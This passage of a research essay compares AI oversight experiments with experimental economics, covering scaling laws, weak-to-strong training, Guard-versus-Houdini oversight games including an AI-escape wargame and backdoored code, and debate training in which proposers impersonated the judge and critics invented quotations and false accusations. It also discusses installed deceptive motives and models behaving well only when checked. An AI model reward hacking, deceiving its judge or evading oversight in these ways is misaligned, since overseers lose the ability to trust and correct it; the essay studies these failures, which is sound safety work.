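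| Value of *r* | Groups of 4 and 10 | Groups of 40 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Gave more than at 0.30 | Gave about as much as small groups did |
| 0.30 | Gave less | Gave about as much as at 0.75 |
| 0.03 | Not tested | Gave little (groups of 40 only) |

Neither finding from the small groups held in large ones. When the return *r* was 0.30, large groups gave more than small ones, so group size now mattered. Raising *r* from 0.30 to 0.75 no longer changed how much people gave. Large groups gave at least as much as small ones, so the common assumption that they give less was wrong here too.

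The unusual procedure could have caused this result. Students who missed a round counted as giving nothing, and in the smallest groups, when *r* was low, as many as 60 per cent missed the later rounds. So Isaac and colleagues linked laboratories in Indiana and Arizona and ran three cash experiments with 40 people each. Each experiment cost more than $900. These groups gave even more than the groups playing for extra credit.

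Isaac and colleagues suggest that players give in order to encourage others to give. Someone who gives one token loses 1 − *r* cents. To make up the loss, the other *N* − 1 players must between them give (1 − *r*)/*r* tokens, which is an average of

$$\frac{1-r}{r(N-1)}$$

tokens each. When *r* is 0.30, this comes to 0.78 tokens in a group of four and 0.26 in a group of ten, but only 0.06 in a group of 40 and 0.02 in a group of 100. In a large group, a tiny response from everyone else is enough. Raising *r* to 0.75 makes the required response smaller still, but it was already close to zero, which may be why the higher return had no visible effect.

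Isaac and colleagues could test this explanation. In a group of 40 with *r* at 0.03, the others would have to give 0.83 tokens each, about as much as in a group of four at 0.30. Players should therefore give little, and their contributions did fall sharply over the ten rounds. The explanation is incomplete, because many players still contributed in the last round, when there was no longer anyone to encourage. Still, a small experiment can be informative about a large group if researchers find the quantity that drives behaviour. The group of four at 0.30 was a much better guide to a group of 40 with a tenth of that return than to one with the same return, for which it was a poor guide.

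Parameter counts may be a similarly poor way to compare AI models. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic's advantage over the judge was a better guide than the judge's ability. If that pattern holds more widely, two small models with a large difference in ability may be a better stand-in than two equally capable large models.

### Proxy models and scaling laws

AI developers have their own long experience of predicting large models from small ones. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe what they are trying to predict as the effect of a change to a training recipe. The recipe, *ψ*, includes everything the developer controls, such as the data, the size of the model and the settings of the training program. Let *a* be a change to it, such as adding more mathematics to the data, and *y* an outcome, such as a score on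 a reasoning test. The effect of the change is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

This is the average score with the change minus the average score without it (∅ stands for no change). The recipe appears on both sides because the change might have a different effect with another recipe.

Measuring the effect directly means training the full model at least twice, which is too expensive for the largest models. Developers instead train proxy models, which follow a scaled-down version of the recipe with far less computing power. Some developers assume the effect is the same at every size, while others assume it changes predictably. For instance, the best learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the model, usually falls as models get larger. A formula fitted to small models to predict such changes is called a scaling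 law.

Scaling laws can be very accurate, especially for validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. König and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with one-thousandth of the computing power.

But proxy models can't confirm the scaling law fitted to them. In the invented example below, each row gives the loss at a certain amount of computing power, according to two formulas that someone might fit to the same small models. With every tenfold increase in computing power, the first formula multiplies the loss by 0.8. The second assumes that the loss can never fall below 1, and multiplies only the part above 1 by 0.733.

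| Computing power | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 2.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.31 | 1.64 |

The formulas agree at the two smallest sizes and differ by 0.05 at the third, which could easily be noise. They differ by 0.33 for a model trained with 1,000 times more computing power than the third. Training more small models would make the fit more precise, but testing whether the formula still holds for a larger model requires training one. König and colleagues therefore describe a scaling law as a claim of external validity. A well-run experiment on proxies shows a causal effect in those proxies, and the law also assumes that the effect continues to larger models in a particular way.

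Results from small models have sometimes failed to hold when the training recipe changed. Several research groups found that their scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Experiments on small models can also identify the best data for one recipe but give the wrong answer when another training setting changes. DeepSeek's scaling law held across a thousandfold increase in computing power, but that doesn't show it would hold under a new recipe. A future superhuman system will probably differ from today's models in both computing power and training recipe.

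Some abilities also seem to appear only above a certain model size. This can happen when a task requires many steps. Suppose a model must complete ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested only the weakest model would probably record a score of zero and have nothing to extrapolate from. Measuring the individual steps would help here, but only if the researcher knew what the steps were.

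Validation loss improves smoothly with scale, which is one reason its scaling laws work. Attempts to predict scores on particular tests have had mixed results. Oversight experiments measure outcomes such as a judge's accuracy or the performance gap recovered (PGR), which resemble test scores more than validation loss. These outcomes also depend on at least two models, so a scaling law would have to cover every combination of overseer and overseen model that might matter.

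### From a small Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 4

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tried to move an oversight method from small models to a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they had AI agents look for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. The weak model, or teacher, was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. They chose this pair because the teacher was better than chance, the student was potentially much better still, and each training run took less than two hours.

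The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the kind of task on which weak-to-strong training had worked worst for Burns and colleagues. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own workspace and started with a different, deliberately vague idea, and they shared results and code. Their best method reached 0.97 after five days, a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

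The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see each score, so the best scores were probably partly due to luck. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on telling right solutions from wrong ones in mathematics and programming. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study, gives the scores.

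| Task | Models | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | Small Qwen models | Best tuned by researchers | PGR 0.23 |
| Chat preferences | Small Qwen models | Agents' best | PGR 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Small Qwen models | Agents' best | PGR 0.94 |
| Programming | Small Qwen models | Agents' best | PGR 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Small Qwen models | Agents' second method | PGR 0.75 |
| Programming | Small Qwen models | Agents' second method | Made matters worse |
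| Chat preferences | Small Qwen models | EM Posterior | PGR 0.78 |
| Chat preferences | Claude Sonnet 4 | EM Posterior | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

The agents' best method kept most of its value on mathematics and about half on programming, where it was still twice as good as the researchers' best result. The second method went from helpful to harmful on programming, even though the models were unchanged. It relied heavily on the answers the student would give before any training, which were much poorer for programming than for mathematics.

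The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The technical report identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, although Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked on Sonnet.

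EM Posterior tries to correct the teacher's mistakes before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, judging by how confident it is and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label into a probability that each reply is the better one.
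4. Train the student on these probabilities, then repeat the process with its new opinions.

Suppose the student thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that reply A is better, but the teacher chooses B and is right 60 per cent of the time on such examples. The combined probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student is only 52 per cent sure of A, the result is 0.42 and the teacher's choice stands. With these numbers, the student can correct its teacher only when it is more than 60 per cent confident.

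Wen and colleagues say this failed because Sonnet's preferences between the replies were too weak. They suspect they didn't bring out what the model knew, because they only had it choose A or B in a single word. Letting it reason first might have revealed stronger preferences. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The result also doesn't show that size was the problem. The model, the data, the training system and the wording of the question to the student all changed between the two tests, and any of them could have removed the benefit. A gain of half a point also can't be compared directly with a PGR of 0.78, which is the share of a performance gap that was recovered. To isolate size, researchers would have to run the method on models of several sizes from one family, with the same data, and see at what size it stopped working.

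Researchers who test methods only on small models could also discard some that would work on larger ones. Methods that used reinforcement learning, or that taught the student through examples in its instructions, mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think these might work on more capable ones.

### Predicting oversight from a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find a scaling law for oversight itself. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, a system that tries to get past it. Each model receives an Elo score for each role, as chess players do. If the Guard's score is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

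$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9 per cent of the time.

These scores measure skill at one game. To predict how future models would do, Engels and colleagues needed to know how that skill depends on general ability, which they measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill to stay flat while models were too weak to play the game at all, then rise linearly with general ability, then level off once models played perfectly. Scores in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern, levelling off after models had found the winning strategy.

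Engels and colleagues then had models play four games that resemble oversight.

- In Mafia, five villagers have to find the one hidden opponent among them before it eliminates too many of them. Both sides improved with general ability, the villagers faster.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. Better judges won more often, but better debaters were no more successful at misleading them.
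- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it fails on one secret input, and the Guard has to notice. More able Houdinis did much better, while Guards improved only slightly.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, and a third model decides what happens. Guards improved with ability and Houdinis mostly didn't.

They also considered nested scalable oversight, a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps helps in some games and hurts in others. For example, each extra point of general ability might add one point of skill in either role, and the target might be 400 points above the first overseer. If the rules give the Guard a 400-point lead over an equally able Houdini, a single step succeeds half the time.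 With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. If the rules give the Guard no lead, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps both succeed 6 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and the resulting chance of success when the target is 400 points above the first overseer. The chance was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames, and it generally fell further as the target became more able. Debate's much higher predicted rate is still barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

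These numbers come from extending straight lines beyond the data. The 14 models Engels and colleagues used had general scores from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The calculation also assumes that neither side's skill levels off, although skill did level off in the counting game. The true rates would be lower if Guards reach their limit first and higher if Houdinis do.

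The straight-line trend may not continue in Backdoor Code. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked, and the working ones were no harder for Guards to spot than those of weaker Houdinis. Once nearly every altered program works, Houdinis can't improve much more in this way. Stronger models may then start to hide their changes better, but we can't extrapolate from these games to predict when that would begin or how quickly it would proceed.

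The models also came from several companies and differed in much more than ability. König and colleagues warn that comparing existing models can confuse one cause with another, because newer models usually differ from older ones in both design and training data. For example, if recent training happened to make models more suspicious of code, Guards would appear to improve with general ability, but the trend might not continue in models trained differently.

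Small errors in the lines also change the predictions a lot. Under the Elo formula, a Guard 400 points behind in skill wins 9 per cent of games. If the extrapolation is off by 200 points, the true figure could be 3 per cent or 24 per cent. A chain of overseers uses smaller gaps, some of them within the tested range, but it also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they may not be. A model that got past its overseer at one step would be the overseer at the next.

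## Do results hold when the system has more to gain by misleading its overseer?

The models in Engels and colleagues' games tried to get past their overseers because the rules told them to, and they got only a better score if they succeeded. A superhuman system could have far more to gain. A false answer that passes inspection may bring it reward in training, and once people rely on the system, deception could get it money, computing power or freedom from correction. Experimental economists face a similar problem, because someone who treats others fairly when ten dollars is at stake may not do so when a month's wages are at stake.

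### What larger sums change in people

According to Levitt and List, the median offer in a dictator game fell from 40 to 20 per cent when Carpenter and colleagues raised the sum from $10 to $100, though the median gift still rose from $4 to $20. Cherry and colleagues compared $10 with $40 and found no perceptible difference. If offers fell by the same number of percentage points each time the sum doubled, the first result would imply an offer of about 28 per cent at $40. So either the effect begins above $40 or the two experiments differed in some other way.

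In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent. Refusing a 10 per cent offer to punish a stingy proposer costs the responder only $1 when the sum is $10, but $100 when it is $1,000.

Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, ran this game in the Slovak Republic with sums from 60 to 1,500 koruna, the largest being about eight days' wages. The stakes made little difference to how beginners played. Over repeated rounds, however, responders refused fewer offers when the sum was large, and proposers slowly began to offer less. Slonim and Roth attribute the lower offers to proposers learning that these were safer at high stakes.

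Proposers in ultimatum games seldom make very low offers, so most experiments have few refusals to compare. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues designed an experiment in India that produced many low offers and used much larger sums than earlier studies. Responders were less likely to refuse a given percentage when more money was at stake.

An oversight experiment could miss an effect of higher stakes if it ends before the system has learned what it can get away with, or if it rarely gives the system a chance to gain by lying.

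Some behaviour hardly responds to money at all. In 2023, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one of them, 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is

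$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078$$

or about 8 per cent, but people usually give a much higher figure.

Some students could earn up to $1.30 and others up to $130, which was more than their typical monthly income. Students offered the larger prize spent about 40 per cent longer on the problems, but they did significantly better on only one of the six types of task, which used questions designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Even with the larger prize, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. A panel of 68 experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted that performance would improve by 25 per cent.

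Larger stakes can change which available action people choose, such as accepting or refusing an offer, but they can't give people an ability they lack. Volunteers who miss a subtle flaw in a proof may therefore be a fair guide to how professionals with much more at stake would perform, as long as the flaw is too difficult for both groups. Volunteers would be a worse guide for a long but easy review, where extra effort helps. If a system is honest when it has little to gain, that is weak evidence about one with a lot to gain, because the system may already be able to lie and larger stakes could lead it to.

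### Optimisation pressure in place of money

Researchers can't raise the stakes for a model just by making its reward larger. In best-of-*n* selection, for example, a model writes *n* answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which answer scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that rescaling probably makes no difference in reinforcement learning either, because the usual training program adjusts for it.

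Researchers can increase the optimisation pressure, which is how hard training or search pushes a system towards whatever its overseer rewards. In best-of-*n* selection, a larger *n* means more pressure. The overseer's mistakes matter little when there are only two answers to choose from, but 60,000 answers probably include one that scores well because of a mistake.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect using GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. They needed a measure of how far selection had moved the answers away from what the model would ordinarily write. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* selection it is

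$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If *d* is the square root of this number, the true quality of the selected answers, compared with the model's ordinary answers, follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

*α* reflects how fast quality rises at first, and *β* how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel the gain. The slope of this curve is *α* − 2*βd*, so quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), then falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The table shows a made-up example with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

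| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

An experimenter who stopped at 147 answers would have seen only improvement. Experimenters can't use the reward model's score to detect when true quality starts to fall, because the score keeps rising.

Random errors alone wouldn't necessarily cause this decline. If the reward model's score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then harder selection favors some answers only because their noise was high, but true quality still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude from the decline that the errors don't fit this pattern.

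They chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tried 60,000. So researchers can sometimes predict the effect of greater pressure from experiments with less pressure, at least when nothing else changes. Changing the size of the reward model changed the formula's coefficients, but smoothly.

The model writing the answers reached its best true quality at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. This could suggest that a more able system doesn't exploit the same overseer any sooner. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, both small by current standards. Selection can also only find mistakes that the model's answers happen to exploit, while a more able system might work out what its overseer's mistakes are.

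The same distance can represent different amounts of pressure under different methods. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-*n* selection does for the same improvement, and its curve has a different shape, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

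Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to define "true" quality, because human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then used the smaller models to select answers. The experiment shows how a score can diverge from the approval it is meant to predict. It can't show how approval diverges from correctness, because whatever the large reward model preferred counted as correct. The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues was about that second gap. Measuring it requires tasks with answers that researchers can check.

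### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models, but most debate experiments have used models that were not trained to win. In 2026 two groups trained debaters on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In both experiments, one model proposed a solution and a critic argued against it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They then present their own result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model takes the place of the human rater. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting mistakes in how it is given.

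A proposer can improve even as its judge gets worse. Suppose that a judge at first accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones. After the critic learns to mislead it, the judge accepts only 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 81 to 48 per cent. But a correct solution is still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training continues to reward correctness. This might be good enough for a developer who wants only a better proposer, but not for one who relies on the judge's verdicts to approve work.

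Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a harder set of problems. Their procedure had four steps.

1. The proposer, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as critic and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The judge itself never trains.
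4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest. Six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The baseline had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution. In a third version, the reward came from the answer key instead of the judge, which gives an approximate ceiling. Kenton and colleagues otherwise used the key only to measure results.

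| Training | Best accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Held up |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. The difference in what happened afterwards may matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop.

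In the baseline, the proposer learned to write comments that looked as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The proposer also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts.

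The two-point advantage in best accuracy is less certain than the statistics suggest. It rests on three baseline runs and four debate runs, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they treated several answers to the same question as independent. In the debate runs, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. The proposer had therefore probably learned less by any given step than in the baseline, so slower training could explain some of the delay in hacking. A baseline run at the same low learning rate would show how much.

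The critic exploited the judge in this experiment too. The judge favoured length, so in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until Kenton and colleagues imposed a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. The two 2026 experiments therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. But a word limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error, and a superhuman system's errors may take far more than 150 words to explain.

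Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge was most accurate when the proposer could reply to the critique, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with no critic. The reply had made no difference for the ordinary judge, so a researcher who tested only that judge would have dropped a step that helped the weaker one.

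The weaker judge also changed how the critic behaved. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and put its claims in bold and capitals. The proposer used similar tactics in its reply. Accuracy improved even though both sides had learned these tactics, so accuracy alone is a risky basis for predicting how such debaters would behave with a judge who couldn't check the mathematics at all.

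Even the ordinary judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems alone, not far behind the best debate-trained proposer it supervised, which solved about 75 per cent. People overseeing a superhuman system might be unable to solve any of the problems. The judge and the debaters also had similar designs and training data, so they may share blind spots that people don't have and lack some that people do.

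Tricks for persuading the judge seem to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on practised ones. The gap in reward was smaller for models trained to persuade the judge. This may be because a judge has the same weakness on every question, while each problem needs different mathematics. If so, a model that learns to fool a judge on a few tasks where this is easy could go on to use the same tricks everywhere.

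Researchers sometimes use best-of-*n* selection instead of training debaters because it takes less compute, but the two methods may produce different results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues found in 2026 that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that selecting for more persuasive critiques added little. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, by contrast, a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer was no better than having no critic. The two projects differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. But training can gradually produce behaviour that a model would almost never have shown before, whereas selection can only choose among things the model already writes.

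Experiments without training can also make debate look less useful than it is. They compare judges' accuracy at a single point in time, but the main benefit Kenton and colleagues found was that accuracy held up as training continued.

### Installed motives

More training increases the pressure on a model to mislead its overseer, but in these experiments the model still gains only a favourable verdict on a mathematics answer. Researchers cannot safely offer a model control of a company's computers to see whether it would lie to get it. They can instead give a model a motive to deceive, then test whether their methods find or remove that motive. They call a model deliberately trained to have a fault a "model organism", after the animals, such as fruit flies, that biologists study in place of other species.

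Installing a known motive in a model resembles Smith's induced value method, which used payments to give traders known preferences. Knowing the model's goal lets researchers check whether a detection method is right. But Smith's traders already wanted money, whereas researchers have to change the model's goal, and a motive they install may affect behavior differently from one that arises in ordinary training.

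Kenton and colleagues' experiment allows a limited comparison because it includes both installed and spontaneous faults. They installed motives through instructions rather than training, which makes this a mild version of a model organism. In some runs they told the proposer to give a wrong final answer, and in others they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The spontaneous faults included pretending to be the judge.

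| Fault | Origin | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer gives wrong answers on purpose | Instruction | Disappeared |
| Critic invents errors to mislead a weak judge | Instruction | Persisted |
| Proposer pretends to be the judge | Arose in training without a critic | Spread to nearly every solution |
| Critic rarely admits that a solution is correct | Arose in training, despite an instruction to be honest | Became more common |

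At first, the proposer obeyed the instruction and its accuracy was very low. It then learned to ignore the instruction, and its best accuracy was about the same as in ordinary runs. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

Further training remedied this fault but worsened the proposer's habit of pretending to be the judge, so a researcher who looked only at the first fault would be too confident in training as a remedy. Whether a fault was installed or arose on its own doesn't fully explain the difference, because the critic's installed habit of inventing errors also survived. The persistent faults all helped the model win. An installed fault may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for one that arises on its own, provided that the training rewards both.

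Telling the proposer to give wrong answers could even make the problem look milder. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer given this instruction exploited the judge more slowly than the one with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues think the misinstructed proposer spent about the first fifth of training learning to ignore the instruction, and by then its rewards were already so high that it had less to gain from exploiting the judge.

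A motive installed by training may last longer than an instruction. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported that deception they had trained into models persisted through safety training. Kenton and colleagues cite this work as an example of learned misalignment, which they have not yet tested debate against. So whether training removes a fault from a model organism could depend on how researchers installed the fault.

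### Finding faults that nobody installed

Kenton and colleagues didn't compare detection methods, but the behaviour they describe shows why a method that catches a deliberately installed fault could miss one that arises in training. The proposer that was secretly told to give a wrong answer sometimes jumped to conclusions its working didn't support. It also sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A program that looked for such admissions would catch some of these solutions. It would probably find nothing in solutions from a proposer that had learned to impersonate the judge, because that proposer had no secret instruction to mention.

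A program that looked for fake comments from the judge would have the opposite problem. It would catch nearly every solution from late in the baseline run but probably miss the deliberate wrong answers. Comparing the final answer with an answer key would catch both kinds of error, but the overseer of a superhuman system has no answer key.

A more general method might look for signs inside the model that it represents something as false. This could work on a model that represents the right answer but follows an instruction to give another. It might not work on a model that has only learned which phrases win votes, without computing whether its answer is correct. Researchers have to determine case by case whether reward hacking involves anything like an intention to deceive, and when they install that intention in a model organism, they assume the answer is yes for that model.

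König and colleagues describe a related problem in privacy research. To study how much a model remembers of its training data, researchers often take a finished model and train it further on private text, repeating the text several times. Ordinary training goes through most of its data only once, and models tend to forget what they saw early on. The cheaper experiment therefore overestimates how much private text an attacker could recover from a model trained the ordinary way. König and colleagues call this a threat to construct validity, because the experiment measures the effect of a different training process.

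A model organism may have the same weakness. If researchers install a fault by training a finished model on many similar examples, the fault might be stronger and easier to find than one that developed gradually alongside the model's other abilities. The privacy research gives a reason to expect detection rates from model organisms to be too high, although it doesn't show that deception is easier to find when it is installed this way.

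### Can researchers give a model a known motive?

The best argument for treating reward as a model's equivalent of money also comes from the debate experiments. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. In others, they told it to present the strongest case against the proposer. The reward was the same in both, and in both the critic learned to attack and to quibble over the wording of problems. Smith required payment to outweigh everything else that might influence participants, and here the reward outweighed the instructions.

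Knowing a model's motives also lets researchers measure a detector's mistakes. If they plant a fault in 50 models out of 100, and the detector flags 40 of those 50 and five of the others, they know that it misses 20 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. When faults arise without anyone's knowledge, researchers can't calculate these rates, and if the detector reports nothing, they can't tell whether it missed a fault or there was none to find. Model organisms can also show that a method fails, because a detector that can't find a simple fault planted by its own designers is unlikely to find a subtler one.

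But experimenters who control a model's reward don't necessarily control the motives it learns. Smith could assume that his buyers already liked money and would want more of it tomorrow. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and several different motives could produce the same behaviour. A critic that attacks every solution might be trying to win, or it might have acquired a habit of attacking. The two would look alike in the experiment but could act differently if a new way to win appeared that didn't involve attacking. Researchers studying the effects of larger stakes need to know which kind of critic they have, because a larger prize should tempt a critic that is trying to win but shouldn't affect one that attacks out of habit.

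Researchers also can't install faults they haven't thought of. Google DeepMind's proposer pretended to be the judge, though nobody had asked it to. And some faults may spread beyond the tasks where they arose. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which observed that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment. A model organism with one narrow fault would be a poor stand-in for a model in which exploiting a grader had led to other bad behaviour.

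Researchers can combine the strengths of both approaches by training a model on problems with known answers. They can reward the model through a weak judge, let it find its own ways of misleading that judge, and then use the answer key to see where it succeeded. The faults would arise from training, but researchers would still have a correct count to compare a detector with. If they developed a detector on model organisms and then tried it on these models without adjusting it, they would learn whether success on installed faults predicts success on faults that arise from training. The test would cover faults that are rewarded during training, but researchers would learn little from it about a system that behaves well throughout training because it expects to gain more later.

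## Does behaviour in a test match behaviour in use?

A system may behave well only while it expects someone to check its work. Scrutiny is a term in the Levitt–List model, and economists have measured its effect by comparing people who know they are being studied with people who don't. AI researchers now make similar comparisons, but AI systems increasingly recognise tests without being told.

### Card dealers in the laboratory and at work

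A baseball card's value depends on small flaws that a professional grader can see but most buyers can't, so a dealer can easily sell a mediocre card as a good one. In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, List (2005) tested whether dealers still reward generous buyers, using a series of experiments that moved from the laboratory to the dealers' ordinary business.

1. Dealers and customers played an abstract game for money. A buyer offered a price, and the seller then chose a quality, with higher quality costing the seller more. Sellers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, as students do in the same game.
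2. List rewrote the instructions so that the game was about a real card, a 1990 Frank Thomas. Behaviour changed little.
3. In a room used for the experiment, buyers bought real Thomas cards from 30 dealers face to face. Each dealer received one offer of $20 for a card of grade 9 and one of $65 for a card of grade 10, the highest.
4. Buyers made the same two offers to 50 dealers on the floor of sports-card shows. These dealers didn't know about the study.

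A grading company then graded every card from the last two steps.

| Setting | Average grade for $20 | Average grade for $65 | Value for $20 | Value for $65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 8.1 | 9.1 | $19.73 | $41.33 |
| Trading floor | 7.1 | 8.2 | About $8 | About $20 |

Dealers gave better cards for more money both in the laboratory and on the trading floor, but the cards on the floor were about a grade worse and worth less than half as much. In the laboratory, local dealers behaved like dealers from elsewhere. On the floor, local dealers, who attended shows in the area regularly or had a business to protect, gave cards about 1.5 grades better for $65 than for $20. Dealers from elsewhere, who were unlikely to meet the buyer again, gave cards that were hardly any better for the higher price.

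To rule out the possibility that local dealers were simply kinder, List also bought 150 tickets and ticket stubs from sporting events, for which no grading service existed until June 2003. The grading company announced the service that April. Before the announcement, neither group rewarded buyers who offered more. After it, local dealers did, even before grading began, while the other dealers still didn't. Local dealers therefore rewarded generosity only when a buyer might later find out the quality of what they had sold.

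Dealers' promises followed the same pattern. In the laboratory, no dealer who named a grade handed over a worse card. On the floor, when ticket grading was available or on its way, local dealers kept 47 per cent of their promises and non-local dealers kept about 9 per cent. Before anyone had announced ticket grading, local dealers broke 18 of their 22 promises.

Scrutiny may not explain the whole difference, because the dealers in the laboratory had also agreed to take part. Levitt and List report that dealers who declined the laboratory experiment were less generous on the floor than those who accepted, although the estimate is imprecise. The samples of non-local dealers were also too small to rule out a little generosity.

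The overseer of a superhuman system may have no way to find out whether its answers are correct, but most oversight experiments use questions with known answers. If a model's honesty depends on the prospect of a later check, these experiments test it under conditions that favour honesty.

### Anonymity in the laboratory

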